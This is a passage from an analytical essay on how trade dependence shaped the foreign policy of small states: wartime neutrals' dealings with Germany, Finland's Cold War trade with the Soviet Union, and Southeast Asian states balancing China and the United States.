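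Sweden also made military concessions. In July 1941 it let a fully equipped German division cross its territory from Norway to Finland. By American estimates, German soldiers made 250,000 trips across Sweden in each direction during the war, and the railways carried 250,000 tons of German equipment. Swedish warships escorted German supply ships along the coast. In return, Germany let some Swedish ships through its blockade to trade with the West.

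In September 1943 Britain and the United States offered Sweden more oil and rubber, and Sweden agreed to end the troop transit and the naval escorts and to sell Germany less ore and fewer bearings. Its ore exports to Germany fell from 9.5 million tons in 1943 to 7 million in 1944. But the agreement didn't cover the steel used to make bearings, and Sweden promised to send Germany about 30,000 tons of it, which largely made up for the missing bearings.

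Germany made nearly 90% of the bearings it used. The Swedish company SKF supplied up to 70% of the rest, or roughly 7% of the total. These imports became more valuable after American bombers attacked the bearing factories at Schweinfurt in August and October 1943. In April 1944 the Americans agreed to buy $5 million of SKF's output to keep it from Germany, and in October they prepared to threaten the company with blacklisting. According to a telegram in the State Department records, SKF was already preparing to stop the exports, but the Swedish diplomat Erik Boheman still wanted the Allies to send the threat. He presumably wanted something to show the Germans.

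### Swiss credit, gold and railways

Switzerland also had almost no coal, and Germany halted deliveries in June 1940 as France collapsed. Under an agreement of 9 August 1940, Germany resumed deliveries and Switzerland gave it a credit of 150 million francs through their clearing account. In July 1941 the Swiss raised the limit to 850 million. Germany could therefore order Swiss machine tools and weapons without paying immediately. The economic historian Eric Golson, writing for VoxEU, put the unpaid balance at nearly 10.7% of Swiss GDP in 1945.

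Swiss francs were at least as useful to Germany as Swiss goods. Other neutrals didn't want marks, but they would accept francs. The Reichsbank got francs by selling the Swiss National Bank about 1.2 billion francs' worth of gold, much of which Germany had looted from the central banks of occupied countries. According to RFE/RL, the 1998 American study found that francs obtained this way helped pay for Swedish ore, Iberian tungsten and Turkish chromium.

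Switzerland also controlled the shortest railways between Germany and Italy. It let German coal, but not German troops, through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels, and its army prepared to blow up the tunnels if Germany invaded. Switzerland was slower than the other neutrals to restrict this traffic, partly because Axis forces surrounded it until Allied troops reached its western border in the late summer of 1944. Until then, the Allies could promise supplies but had no secure way to deliver them.

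### The competition for tungsten

Tungsten, which comes from an ore called wolfram, hardens cutting tools and armour-piercing shells. Germany relied on Spain and Portugal for it because the Allied blockade cut off most other sources. By early 1944 the Allies estimated Germany's minimum need at about 3,500 tons of ore a year. The Allies had enough tungsten from elsewhere, but bought Iberian ore to keep it out of German hands, a practice called preemptive or preclusive buying.

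The figures below, in tons, come from *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Spain* and *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Portugal*. They exclude most smuggling.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, from Portugal | 2,038 | 2,040–2,220 | 2,097 | about 900 |
| Germany, from Spain | up to 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,190 | at least 866, to July |
| Allies, from Spain | 32 | almost 1,000 | 3,335 | – |

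Allied purchases of ore in Spain rose about a hundredfold in two years, yet Germany bought slightly more in 1943 than in 1941. High prices had led Spaniards to mine much more. Preemptive buying works badly when producers can expand, because the buyer has to pay for the new output as well as the old. But it did make the ore much more expensive for Germany. By August 1943 Germany had run out of pesetas and owed Spain about 425 million.

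Spain used Germany's shortage of money to get weapons on better terms. A secret agreement in December 1942 had promised Germany fixed quantities of Spanish goods, but it soon collapsed. In new talks in 1943, Germany asked for a 400% markup on arms, or five times what they cost it. Spain insisted on paying cost, and Germany gave way, promising up to 216 million marks' worth of arms on those terms. Spain also agreed to repay its civil war debt to Germany, which gave Germany pesetas to spend on tungsten.

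Portugal's leader, António de Oliveira Salazar, didn't let the Allies and Germany outbid each other. From 1942, each side could export ore from its own mines up to a limit, plus a fixed share of what independent miners produced. A state commission charged both the same price. The Allies' greater supply of hard currency therefore gave them little advantage. A secret agreement of January 1942 allowed Germany up to 2,800 tons in return for coal, steel and fertiliser. Another in April 1943 allowed 2,100 tons, and Germany promised 40,000 tons of steel, railway cars, fertiliser and war material, all at favourable prices. Portugal justified the deal by pointing out that the Allies had refused to reduce their prices for fertiliser and oil.

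Salazar also helped the Allies by agreeing in August 1943 to let British forces use bases in the Azores, from which aircraft could hunt German submarines. Britain promised to declare war on Spain if Spain attacked Portugal, and sent anti-aircraft guns and fighters. Salazar kept selling tungsten to Germany, but evidently no longer feared the Germans enough to refuse Britain the bases.

The Allies relied more on threats once they no longer feared driving the neutrals towards Germany. An American telegram about Portugal in the State Department records for 1943 called oil "our key card." The Allies halted oil shipments to Spain in January 1944. On 2 May Spain agreed to limit its tungsten exports to Germany to 580 tons for the year, of which it had already sent 300. Hansard (1944) gives the schedule as 20 tons in each of May and June, then no more than 40 a month. Intercepted messages showed that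 Germany had obtained about 286 tons more than the annual limit by July, but the trade ended in August when the French-Spanish border closed.

In March, Salazar told Churchill that Germany would regard a ban on tungsten exports as hostile. After the Americans and then the British pressed him harder, he stopped all tungsten mining and exports on 5 June. He applied the ban to both sides, which made it easier to call neutral, although only Germany badly needed the ore.

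### Turkey's alliance with Britain and France

Turkey is the most direct test of Hirschman's theory among the neutrals. Between 1929 and 1938, Germany's share of Turkish exports rose from 13% to 43%, and its share of Turkish imports from 15% to 47%, according to Kurat's *A Survey of Economic Policy in the Turco-German Trade*. Greece also sold 43% of its exports to Germany in 1938. Kurat adds that many Turkish crops were not of a standard quality and were hard to sell elsewhere, and that Turkish factories needed German spare parts. Hirschman's theory predicts that a government this dependent on Germany would be reluctant to ally with Germany's enemies.

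Turkey and Britain announced on 12 May 1939 that they would cooperate if aggression led to war in the Mediterranean. Two days later Hitler stopped deliveries of heavy weapons to Turkey, which was waiting for sixty Messerschmitt aircraft. In August Germany stopped issuing import licences for Turkish seasonal crops, to force Turkey to extend their trade agreement. Turkey refused outright to extend it after Germany signed its pact with the Soviet Union on 23 August. Turkish growers soon had unsold crops and couldn't get advances to pay for the harvest. Turkey still signed an alliance with Britain and France on 19 October.

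Germany had done what Hirschman thought a dominant trading partner could do, but Turkey still signed a treaty with the Allies. Its main reason was probably military. Italy had occupied Albania in April, seemingly with German support, and now Germany was working with the Soviet Union, Turkey's old rival. The Allies also offered compensation. The Foreign Office's *Treaty of Mutual Assistance* (1940) includes a £25 million credit for weapons and a £15 million loan in gold, which Turkey could repay in its own currency for the Allies to spend on Turkish tobacco.

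Under its 1939 treaty with Britain and France, Turkey had to help them if aggression by a European power brought them into a war in the Mediterranean, or if they went to war to honour their guarantees to Greece and Romania. In other wars it had to consult them and remain at least benevolently neutral. But a protocol exempted Turkey from any action that would bring it into armed conflict with the Soviet Union. *An Overlooked Fact About the 1939 Anglo-French-Turkish Treaty* (2022) describes another clause, which freed Turkey from its obligations if the promised arms and credits didn't arrive. The Allies soon tried to remove that clause.

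Italy's entry into the war in June 1940 appeared to meet the first condition. Turkey invoked the Soviet protocol, argued that France could no longer do its part, and declared itself a non-belligerent on 26 June. It stayed out when Italy, and later Germany, invaded Greece. On 18 June 1941 it signed a treaty of friendship with Germany, whose troops had by then reached Bulgaria.

Turkey's alliance with Britain and France affected its chromium trade. In January 1940 Britain and France agreed to buy all of Turkey's chromium ore exports for two years, and Britain later extended this through 1942. Turkey sent Germany none until January 1943, even though Germany was at its strongest for much of that time. In the Clodius agreement of October 1941, Turkey promised Germany up to 90,000 tons a year for 1943 and 1944 in exchange for weapons, with deliveries to start only after the British contract expired.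 The State Department study puts deliveries at more than 45,700 tons for 1943, while Kurat gives 13,564 tons for 1943 and 56,649 for 1944. Even Kurat's total is only 39% of the 180,000-ton maximum, partly because Germany delivered the weapons late.

Trade with Germany in other goods recovered sooner. By January 1940 Britain could supply only about 5% of what Turkey wanted, according to Kurat, and it couldn't take all the crops that Germany used to buy. In March Turkey agreed to exchange olive oil, mohair and other goods worth £5.2 million for German spare parts. Dependence on Germany thus limited how far Turkey could shift its trade, but it didn't prevent the alliance.

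By 1943 the Allies wanted Turkey to fight. Its leaders asked for air cover and large quantities of weapons, and said that Germany and Bulgaria would probably retaliate. In February 1944 Britain and the United States stopped sending arms, but Turkey stayed out of the war. The Allies had more success with a smaller demand. On 14 April they threatened a blockade if Turkey renewed its agreements to supply Germany with war materials. Hansard (1944) records the foreign secretary telling Parliament that all chromium exports to Germany had stopped by the morning of 21 April. Losing Allied trade would have hurt Turkey more than giving up some German trade, but much less than a war. Turkey broke off relations with Germany in August and declared war in February 1945, when it had little reason left to fear retaliation.

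Germany coped with the loss of Turkish chromium better than it had expected. In November 1943 its armaments minister, Albert Speer, warned that without Turkish supplies the stockpile would last 5.6 months and most weapons production would stop one to three months later. In September 1944 he expected production to continue until January 1946, about twenty months after those supplies had ended. A seller of a scarce material may therefore have less power than its customer's forecasts suggest, because the customer can use less of it and save it for the most important products.

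### Whether trade kept the neutrals independent

Dozens of European states declared themselves neutral when the war began, but few were still neutral in 1945. Golson, in *The economics of neutrality*, argued that those that stayed neutral offered economic concessions to make up for their military weakness. Promises could help even when they were largely unfulfilled. Spain, for example, promised Germany 100,000 workers but never had as many as 10,000 there.

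But willingness to trade wasn't enough to prevent invasion. Denmark, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands also traded with Germany, but it invaded all four in 1940 because it wanted Norway's coast and a route into France. Conquest could also be profitable. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* reports that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany during the occupation.

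A neutral that could resist invasion or destroy what Germany wanted could make trade a better choice for Germany than conquest. Suppose Germany pays a neutral 80 million marks a year for ore worth 100 million, a gain of 20 million. If it invades, it gets the ore free but spends 30 million a year on a garrison, and the wrecked mines produce nothing for the first two years. After four years, Germany has gained 80 million either way. It should trade if it needs the ore for a war it expects to win within four years, and invade if it is planning for longer than that. On this view, the neutral's army and trade together protected it, and perhaps only while Germany was busy elsewhere. Hitler planned to invade Turkey once he had defeated the Soviet Union.

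Geography explains more of the difference between the neutrals than the scarcity of their exports does. Turkey could refuse to sell chromium in 1940, when no German army was near its border. Sweden had German troops next door in Norway and Denmark, and it let a German division cross its territory even though Germany needed its ore. I think scarcity mainly helped the neutrals get better terms, while distance from the German army did more to determine whether they could refuse altogether. Sweden's caution in 1944 fits this. In May, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull wrote that the Swedes were convinced Germany would almost certainly attack if they fully met Allied demands. Sweden stopped supplying Germany with bearings and ore only that autumn, when Germany was losing on every front.

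## Finland's trade with the Soviet Union and the limits on its foreign policy

Finland had fewer options after 1944 than the wartime neutrals, which could play Germany and the Allies against each other. It had lost two wars to the Soviet Union, the second as Germany's partner, and no Western power offered to defend it. For the next 45 years it kept its elections and its market economy but avoided opposing Soviet foreign policy. Critics called this Finlandization, a term for when a small country keeps its independence and political system while a powerful neighbour limits its foreign policy.

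Austrians used Finland as an example of the wrong kind of neutrality in the 1950s, according to *Neutrality as Identity?* (Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi, 2016). The word "Finlandisation" became widely known in the 1970s through West Germany, where conservatives used it to attack Willy Brandt's policy of improving relations with the Soviet bloc. Finns resented the word, and *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'* reports that they thought their critics knew little about Finland's real position.

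### The 1948 treaty

Finland and the Soviet Union signed a Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance in April 1948. It required Finland to fight if Germany or one of its allies attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. The Soviet Union would help if necessary, but its help was not automatic and the two governments would consult first. The treaty was milder than the Eastern European ones because Finland had to fight only on its own territory.

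In their 1948 treaty, Finland and the Soviet Union each promised not to join an alliance directed against the other. The peace treaty of 1947 had already capped the Finnish army at 34,400 men and the air force at 60 aircraft. Finland's treaties therefore limited its ability to balance through either alliances or arms, regardless of how much it sold to the Soviet Union.

### Oil for ships and clothing

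Finland's trade with the Soviet Union grew out of war reparations. From 1944 to 1952, according to Country Studies, Finland delivered goods worth more than 2% of its national product each year. About a third came from its strong forest industries. The rest came from shipbuilding and metalworking, which Finland had to expand to pay the debt and which then needed customers for their added capacity.

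A five-year agreement for 1951–55 turned the deliveries into trade, and seven more followed. The two countries settled their accounts by clearing, as Germany and its Balkan partners had, so no foreign currency changed hands. By the 1980s Finland was exchanging ships, machinery, paper and clothing mainly for oil.

Under the clearing system, Finland paid for Soviet oil with goods, so its exports to the Soviet Union rose with the price of oil. Suppose Finland bought 60 million barrels a year at $15 each and paid with $900 million of goods. If the price doubled and Finland still needed as much oil, it could sell the Soviet Union $1.8 billion of goods. Expensive oil usually meant recession in the West, so Soviet orders grew when Western orders shrank.

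| Period | Soviet share |
|---|---|
| Late 1940s | Over 30% of all trade at its highest, including reparations |
| 1952–1979 | About 13% of exports on average |
| 1980s | About 20% of exports on average |
| Peak, early to mid-1980s | Over 25% of exports |

*Finland Foreign Trade* (Country Studies) gives the first figure and describes a gradual decline over the next two decades, then a new rise after the 1973 oil crisis. *Finnish trade with the USSR* (Sutela 2005) gives the peak and an average of about 15% for 1952–90. *The Finnish Great Depression* (Gorodnichenko, Mendoza and Tesar 2012) gives the figure for the 1980s, and the two averages together imply the 13%. Finnish exports were then about a quarter of GDP, so sales to the Soviet Union peaked at 6 or 7% of GDP, nearly twice the share that Ross found for Japan's exports to China in 2014.

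Many of these goods had no other buyer. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union took 85% of Finland's ship exports and 86% of its railway equipment exports. It also paid at least 9.5% above Western prices in the 1980s, according to a Finnish finance ministry study that Gorodnichenko and colleagues cite. Hirschman had expected a state seeking influence to pay such premiums.

The extra payment was small for the country as a whole. When sales to the Soviet Union were 6.5% of GDP, a 9.5% premium was worth about 0.6% of GDP. The premium mattered much more to the few firms that earned it. *Russia in the Finnish Economy* (Ollus and Simola 2006) reports that the five largest exporters made about 40% of the sales in 1989. Around 1980–85, the trade and related construction projects employed about 140,000 people, or 6% of the workforce.

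### The Night Frost crisis of 1958–59

In July 1958 the communist-led People's Democrats became the largest group in parliament, with 50 of its 200 seats. The other main parties formed a broad coalition without them, led by the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm. Soviet leaders distrusted several Social Democrats. The CIA's *Soviet Pressure on Finland* (1958) suggested that the Soviets also feared Finland would borrow from the West and join the OEEC, an economic organisation of Western European states.

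The Soviet government ignored a proposal to open trade talks on 7 October. It also stopped issuing visas to Finns, withdrew its ambassador without the usual notice and stalled on a loan and a fishing agreement. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State*, the American ambassador, Hickerson, reported that Finnish officials worried mainly about trade, because losing it would add to unemployment. Nearly 30,000 people were already out of work, and the CIA thought the number might reach 100,000, about 5% of the labour force, by March.

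The Soviet Union never imposed an embargo. The existing trade agreement ran until the end of December, and in November the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State* still described the Soviets as only "dragging feet". On 4 December Fagerholm's government resigned after the Agrarian ministers left it, arguing that it could no longer maintain good relations with the Soviet Union. President Urho Kekkonen, also an Agrarian, had insisted that they leave. He met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Leningrad in January, and relations recovered.

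The Finnish authorities turned down an American offer of aid, which complicates what looks like a clear success for the influence effect. The U.S. embassy estimated that $60–70 million would support Finland through a trade cutoff while its exporters looked for Western customers. Time valued the next five-year Soviet trade pact at $1.5 billion, or about $150 million a year in each direction, so that much aid would have replaced over 40% of a year's exports to the Soviet Union. If Kekkonen had feared only lost income, he would have had good reason to explore the offer. Either he feared Soviet hostility that money couldn't prevent, or he wanted Fagerholm out of office.

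Kekkonen had beaten Fagerholm for the presidency by only two votes in 1956. The U.S. Department of State's *Despatch From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State*, a 1959 review of the 1958 Night Frost crisis, attributed the crisis mainly to rivalries among Finnish politicians. According to Häikiö's *Suomalaisia historiantulkintoja vuoden 1958 ns. yöpakkaskriisistä*, Johannes Virolainen later reached a similar conclusion, though as one of the Agrarian ministers who resigned, Virolainen had an interest in spreading the blame. Soviet pressure gave one Finnish faction an argument against another. The Soviet government made no open military threat, but the embassy found that almost all Finns worried about their exposed position and doubted that the West would help them in an emergency.

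### The Note Crisis of 1961

The next crisis was about military danger from the start. On 30 October 1961, two months after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet government sent Finland a note asking for military consultations under the 1948 treaty. The Soviets cited a threat from West Germany. Consultations could have led to Soviet troops or bases in Finland, which would have ended the country's neutrality.

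The note also affected Finnish politics. Several parties had united behind Olavi Honka to oppose Kekkonen in the presidential election of early 1962. Kekkonen dissolved parliament and flew to Novosibirsk to see Khrushchev, who agreed to postpone the consultations. Honka withdrew, and Kekkonen easily won another term. Trade continued throughout, so the Soviet Union could influence who governed Finland without restricting it. This makes it harder to attribute the similar result in 1958 to trade.

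Finland gave way, but it also armed itself. Möttölä (2021), in *From Aspiration to Consummation and Transition*, notes that the Soviets never raised the consultations again and that Finland bought many new weapons after the crisis. Some of these, including MiG-21 fighters, came from the Soviet Union. A better-armed Finland could tell the Soviet government that it needed no help defending its territory, but it could also inflict heavier losses on an invader.

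### What Finland kept and what it gave up

Finland kept most of its trade with the West. Country Studies estimates that more than 70% of it was with non-communist states. In 1961 Finland became an associate of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a group led by Britain. The Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, had said beforehand that this was for Finland to decide, but that his country opposed such blocs. *The Impact of the Trade with the Soviet Union on Finnish Economy* (Parkkinen, 1983) reports that Finland then gave Soviet goods the same tariff cuts as EFTA goods. This probably cost little, because Finland bought mostly raw materials from the Soviet Union.

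In 1973 Finland signed a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community. To reassure Soviet leaders, it also signed an agreement with Comecon, the trade organisation of the Soviet bloc. That year the Finnish parliament extended Kekkonen's term by four years without an election, partly for the same reason.

Under Soviet pressure, Finland had stayed out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. After the Night Frost it also dropped its interest in the OEEC. It could trade freely with the West as long as any trade arrangement didn't look like a step towards a political or military bloc.

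Soviet preferences also influenced who could govern. The Social Democrats were out of government from 1958 to 1966, and the conservative National Coalition from 1966 to 1987, even though it was often the second-largest party.

Finnish politicians and editors also censored themselves. Since the Soviet government could always ask for consultations, they tried to guess what might provoke it. As early as 1948, *Time* described an appeal to sugar-coat news about the Soviet Union. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State* of November 1961 reports that, after the Novosibirsk meeting, Kekkonen publicly accepted that nobody in Finland should criticise Khrushchev and that those who disagreed should keep quiet. In 1974, because no major Finnish publisher would print it, the Finnish translation of Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*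 came out in Sweden. People who have to guess at a neighbour's limits may give up more than the neighbour would have demanded, which the American embassy called "anticipatory appeasement" in its 1959 review.

Exporters had good reason to favour such caution, but foreign policy also influenced trade. Kekkonen, who saw trade as a way to maintain Soviet trust, wrote in 1974 that Finland's foreign policy "demands that we do keep the Soviet markets", according to Gorodnichenko and colleagues. They also quote a former Soviet intelligence chief in Finland, who thought Kekkonen had obtained enormous economic benefits in return for short-term political concessions. That fits Wagner's argument that a dominant state often has to give something in return for political favours. It also means that Finland's heavy trade with the Soviet Union was partly a result of its accommodation.

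### The end of Soviet trade

On 6 December 1990 the Soviet government cancelled the trade arrangements without a transition period. Finnish exports to the Soviet Union and its successor states fell by 84% between 1989 and 1992. The telecommunications company Nokia had forecast Soviet sales of 121 million markkaa for January and February 1991, but its actual sales were only 2 million.

The established exporters had fought to keep the clearing system, or at least to get two or three years to adjust. In the 2006 version of his study, Sutela argues that their short-term interests determined the state's trade policy in 1990. They were clearly a powerful domestic constituency, but they were defending the way they got paid, and Sutela's evidence doesn't show that they also restrained Finland's foreign policy.

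Finland's GDP fell by more than 10% between 1990 and 1993, and economists disagree about how much of this was caused by the lost Soviet trade. In estimates from models at the Bank of Finland and the finance ministry, it caused 2 to 3 percentage points of the 6.2% fall in 1991, or a third to a half. Ollus and Simola cite another estimate that it accounted for 30,000 to 40,000 of that year's increase of 150,000 in the number of unemployed.

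Gorodnichenko and colleagues give the trade collapse a much larger role. In their model, Soviet orders disappear, energy becomes 10% more expensive and wages adjust very slowly. Firms therefore cut jobs instead of pay, and the people who lose their jobs spend less on everything else. Output in the model falls 17.2% below trend, compared with the actual 21%. They also point to Sweden, which had its own banking and currency crises but hardly any trade with the Soviet Union, and suffered a milder downturn.

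The model's fall in output is more than ten times the direct loss of exports. The Bank of Finland (2021) reports that exports to the Soviet Union fell from 2.4% of GDP to 0.8% in the winter of 1991, a loss of 1.6 points. The comparison is rough, because some trade had disappeared earlier and the model leaves out the public sector, but a multiple this large is hard to believe when Finland was also coming out of a credit boom. The lower estimates seem more plausible. They imply that a sudden cutoff could cause a serious recession, but far less harm than a Soviet invasion.

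### Whether policy followed trade or military danger

Trade and the Soviet threat collapsed at nearly the same time, so the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1989 | Mikhail Gorbachev recognises Finland's neutrality without reservations |
| September 1990 | Finland declares the 1947 arms limits and the 1948 treaty's references to Germany out of date |
| December 1990 | Soviet government cancels the trade arrangements |
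| December 1991 | Soviet Union dissolves |
| January 1992 | Finland and Russia replace the 1948 treaty |
| March 1992 | Finland applies to join the European Community |
| January 1995 | Finland joins the European Union |
| April 2023 | Finland joins NATO |

Finland rejected the arms limits while its exporters still expected Soviet trade to continue. By then Soviet control of Eastern Europe had collapsed and Germany was about to reunite. Finland lost the trade three months later but didn't apply to join the European Community until after the Soviet Union had dissolved, even though Sweden had applied in July 1991. This order of events suggests that Finland was responding more to the change in military danger than to the change in trade. The trade collapse may still have added to the pressure to join, because Finnish firms needed new customers in the West. Sweden's decision may have added to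 it too.

Trade with Russia later recovered. In 2005 Russia was again Finland's largest export market, taking 11% of Finnish exports, not far below the Soviet Union's average share for 1952–90. Finland didn't leave the European Union or return to its old caution about criticising Russia. It did stay out of NATO, but most Finns saw no urgent need to join.

Pesu (2024) writes in *NATO's new northern direction* that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 prompted Finland to join NATO. Finland applied within three months. Russia was by then buying only about 5% of Finland's exports, so a break would do less economic damage than in the 1980s. But most of the decline in Russia's share had happened years earlier without leading Finland to apply.

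Military danger led Finland to accommodate the Soviet Union in 1961 but to apply to join NATO in 2022. A major difference was that Finns in 1959 doubted the West would come to their aid, while in 2022 NATO's members were willing to admit them and much of the Russian army was fighting in Ukraine.

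## Southeast Asian states between trade with China and security ties to the United States

Unlike Finland during the Cold War, which had no outside protector against its dominant neighbor, Southeast Asian states can cooperate militarily with the United States while trading heavily with China. Because they all deal with the same two powers at the same time, comparing them can show whether the states that depend more on China do less to oppose it.

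### Trade, disputes and military ties

The export figures are approximate, cover 2024 and exclude Hong Kong. Singapore's include many goods made elsewhere and shipped on.

| | Exports to China, % of all exports / % of GDP | Dispute with China at sea | Military ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 24 / 4 | Overlapping claims to waters near the Natuna Islands | French fighters on order; exercises with both powers |
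| Vietnam | 15 / 13 | Islands and waters | Mostly Russian weapons; no allies; trains with China, hosts US warships |
| Philippines | 13 / 2 | Shoals and waters | US treaty ally; nine bases open to US forces; Indian anti-ship missiles |
| Malaysia | 12 / 10 | Islands, waters and gas fields | Has bought Chinese patrol ships; exercises with both powers |
| Singapore | 12 / 11 | None | American F-35s on order; hosts US warships; exercises with both powers |
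| Cambodia | 7 / 4 | None | Naval base expanded with Chinese money; regular exercises with China |

Of the six states, the Philippines opposes China most openly and exports the least to China relative to the size of its economy, which fits the view that trade restrains balancing. Cambodia's alignment, however, does not follow its export markets. Its government has been closer to China than those of the other five, yet it also sells China very little, and in 2024 it sold more than five times as much to the United States.

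Imports and investment fit Cambodia's policy better. China supplies nearly half of Cambodia's imports and about half of the new investment Cambodia approves. Chinese firms also dominate nickel refining in Indonesia but have invested little in the Philippines. But friendly relations may have attracted that investment.

Vietnam depends on trade with both China and the United States. In 2025, $186 billion of its $455 billion in imports (41%) came from China, and $153 billion of its $475 billion in exports (32%) went to the United States. Many of the goods that Vietnamese factories sell to Americans contain Chinese parts, so losing Chinese supplies would also endanger Vietnam's sales to its largest customer.

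Maritime disputes with China also don't fully explain which states turn to the United States for security. The Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia all have claims that conflict with China's, but only the Philippines relies on an American alliance. About 14,000 troops took part in its main yearly exercise with the United States in 2025.

### Kuik's account of hedging

Kuik thinks most Southeast Asian states hedge by combining moves that accept a great power with moves that resist it. Haacke describes these moves in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*. To gain from the relationship, a state trades with the great power, draws it into regional institutions and gives it limited political support. To protect itself, it also finds other trading partners, uses diplomacy to keep any one power from dominating, and improves its armed forces and defence partnerships. The Korea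 Economic Institute's *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) describes the resulting scale, from full balancing to full bandwagoning, with hedging in between.

Governments don't call this hedging because, as Kuik explains in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, announcing it would signal distrust and increase the risks they want to reduce. Vietnam's 2019 defence white paper, for example, avoids calling China a threat. It rules out military alliances, foreign bases, siding with one country against another, and the use of force, but it lets Vietnam develop defence ties with any power if another country threatens its security.

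The main objection is that hedging, defined this way, covers almost everything. Haacke calls it a very large "residual" category, because every mixture short of pure balancing or bandwagoning counts. The Italian institute T.wai makes the same objection and adds that the pure forms are supposedly rare. A term this broad can't help show whether trade changes states' behaviour.

Scholars also disagree about which states are hedging. Two lists in Haacke's survey of the literature have only Singapore in common. Lim and Cooper also count Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei, while Chen and Yang also count Malaysia, Laos and Thailand.

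### Telling hedging from balancing and bandwagoning

Haacke proposes using as indicators how leaders describe a security problem, what they do with their armed forces, and how clearly they signal whom they would join if the danger grew. He designed these indicators mainly to distinguish hedging from balancing, but they can easily be extended to bandwagoning.

| | Hedging | Balancing | Bandwagoning |
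|---|---|---|---|
| How leaders describe the dominant power | A possible future danger | A present threat | A partner to please, even when its conduct harms the country |
| What the armed forces do | Surveillance and limited exercises | A build-up, or complex exercises against a specific attack | Train with the dominant power and keep its rivals out |
| What the state signals about a crisis | Its choice is unclear | It would fight with its own forces or a chosen ally | It would side with the dominant power |

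The military evidence deserves the most weight because, as Haacke warns, weak states often avoid naming a powerful neighbour as a threat. None of the answers depends on how much a country trades, so the test isn't circular.

The Philippines is now balancing on all three counts, while Malaysia is hedging. Vietnam is harder to classify because its signals about a crisis are ambiguous, but it has been rapidly enlarging and fortifying the islands it holds. It is best described as hedging on alliances while doing some internal balancing. Trade may partly explain its restraint about alliances, but Vietnam also shares a land border with China, which invaded it in 1979, and no ally has promised to defend it.

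### What the ISEAS survey measures

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks Southeast Asians each year which power the region should join if it had to choose. *The State of Southeast Asia* had 1,994 respondents in its 2024 edition (ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, 2024) and 2,008 in its 2026 edition (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026). The institute screens people for education, knowledge of ASEAN (the regional association of states) and interest in current affairs. In 2026, 43% worked in the private sector, 21% in government and 20% in universities or research. The rest worked for civil society groups, the media or international organisations.

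The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose China. The rest chose the United States, the only other option. The 2024 figures come from the Indian think tank MP-IDSA.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN average | 50.5 | 47.7 | 52.0 |
| Indonesia | 73.2 | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Malaysia | 75.1 | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Singapore | 38.5 | 47.1 | 66.3 |
| Vietnam | 21.0 | 26.5 | 40.8 |
| Cambodia | 45.0 | 43.0 | 39.0 |
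| Philippines | 16.7 | 13.6 | 23.2 |

The average gives each country equal weight. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025, entered the average in 2026 with only about 67 respondents, so each of them counted almost four times as much as each of the 246 Singaporeans. Without Timor-Leste, China's share would have been 51.4%. *When US Leadership Loses Its Sheen*, published on the institute's commentary site, Fulcrum, warns against reading the result as a regional turn towards China.

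Across the six countries, the rank correlation between choosing China in 2026 and exports to China is only about 0.3, whether exports are measured as a share of total exports or of GDP. Chance could easily produce a correlation that size with so few countries, so the data give little support to Lin and colleagues' suggestion that countries with deep economic ties to China are more inclined to choose it.

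Economic influence can also cause alarm, as Hirschman argued in 1978. Among Vietnamese respondents who named China as the region's most influential economic power, 82% worried about its influence.

The survey measures the opinions of educated people, who don't make policy. In all three years most Cambodian respondents chose the United States, while their government held military exercises with Chinese forces and let China expand Cambodia's main naval base. Singaporean support for China rose by 28 percentage points in two years, but Singapore kept hosting American warships. Respondents also had to pick one power for ASEAN, not for their own country, though only 6.3% of them in 2026 thought ASEAN actually had to choose.

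### The Philippines changes sides twice

In April 2012 Chinese and Philippine ships confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal, a reef both countries claim. Chinese inspectors then tightened their checks on Philippine bananas, and fruit rotted in Chinese ports. China said it had found pests, and its inspectors had complained about them in March, before the standoff. But many Filipinos saw the later checks as punishment because of their timing and severity. China later used trade restrictions to punish larger economies such as South Korea and Australia.

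The Philippines withdrew its ships from Scarborough Shoal in June 2012, and China took control of it. But the pressure didn't stop the Philippines from opposing China. In January 2013 it brought an international case against China's maritime claims, and in 2014 it signed an agreement giving American forces access to its bases. Bananas sold to China made up well under 1% of Philippine exports, so China's checks on banana imports could hurt growers badly without doing much harm to the national economy.

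Rodrigo Duterte became president in June 2016 and set aside the ruling when the Philippines won its legal case two weeks later. In October he announced in Beijing his "separation" from the United States and secured promises of about $24 billion in Chinese investment and loans, most of which never arrived. China also eased its restrictions on Philippine fruit. Duterte's hostility to the United States, which had criticised the killings in his anti-drug campaign, explains his policy better than the interests of banana growers, a possible domestic constituency concentrated around Davao, where he had been mayor. He turned on the Americans much more sharply than the growers' interests required.

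Haacke reports that Kuik saw the Philippines under Duterte moving towards light hedging, while Ann Marie Murphy called it bandwagoning for profit. Duterte's speeches fit Murphy's description, but his actions fit hedging better, because he kept the American defence treaty. In 2020 he gave notice to end the agreement that lets American troops visit, but he restored it in 2021.

Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who took office in June 2022, moved closer to the United States again. In 2023 he opened four more bases to American forces, for a total of nine. Chinese ships repeatedly used water cannon on Philippine vessels. In 2024 the United States brought a medium-range missile launcher to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there.

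| | 2012 | 2016 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of Philippine exports, about | 12% | 11% | 14% | 13% |
| Policy | Opposing China | Turning towards China | Turning back to the United States | Balancing with the United States |

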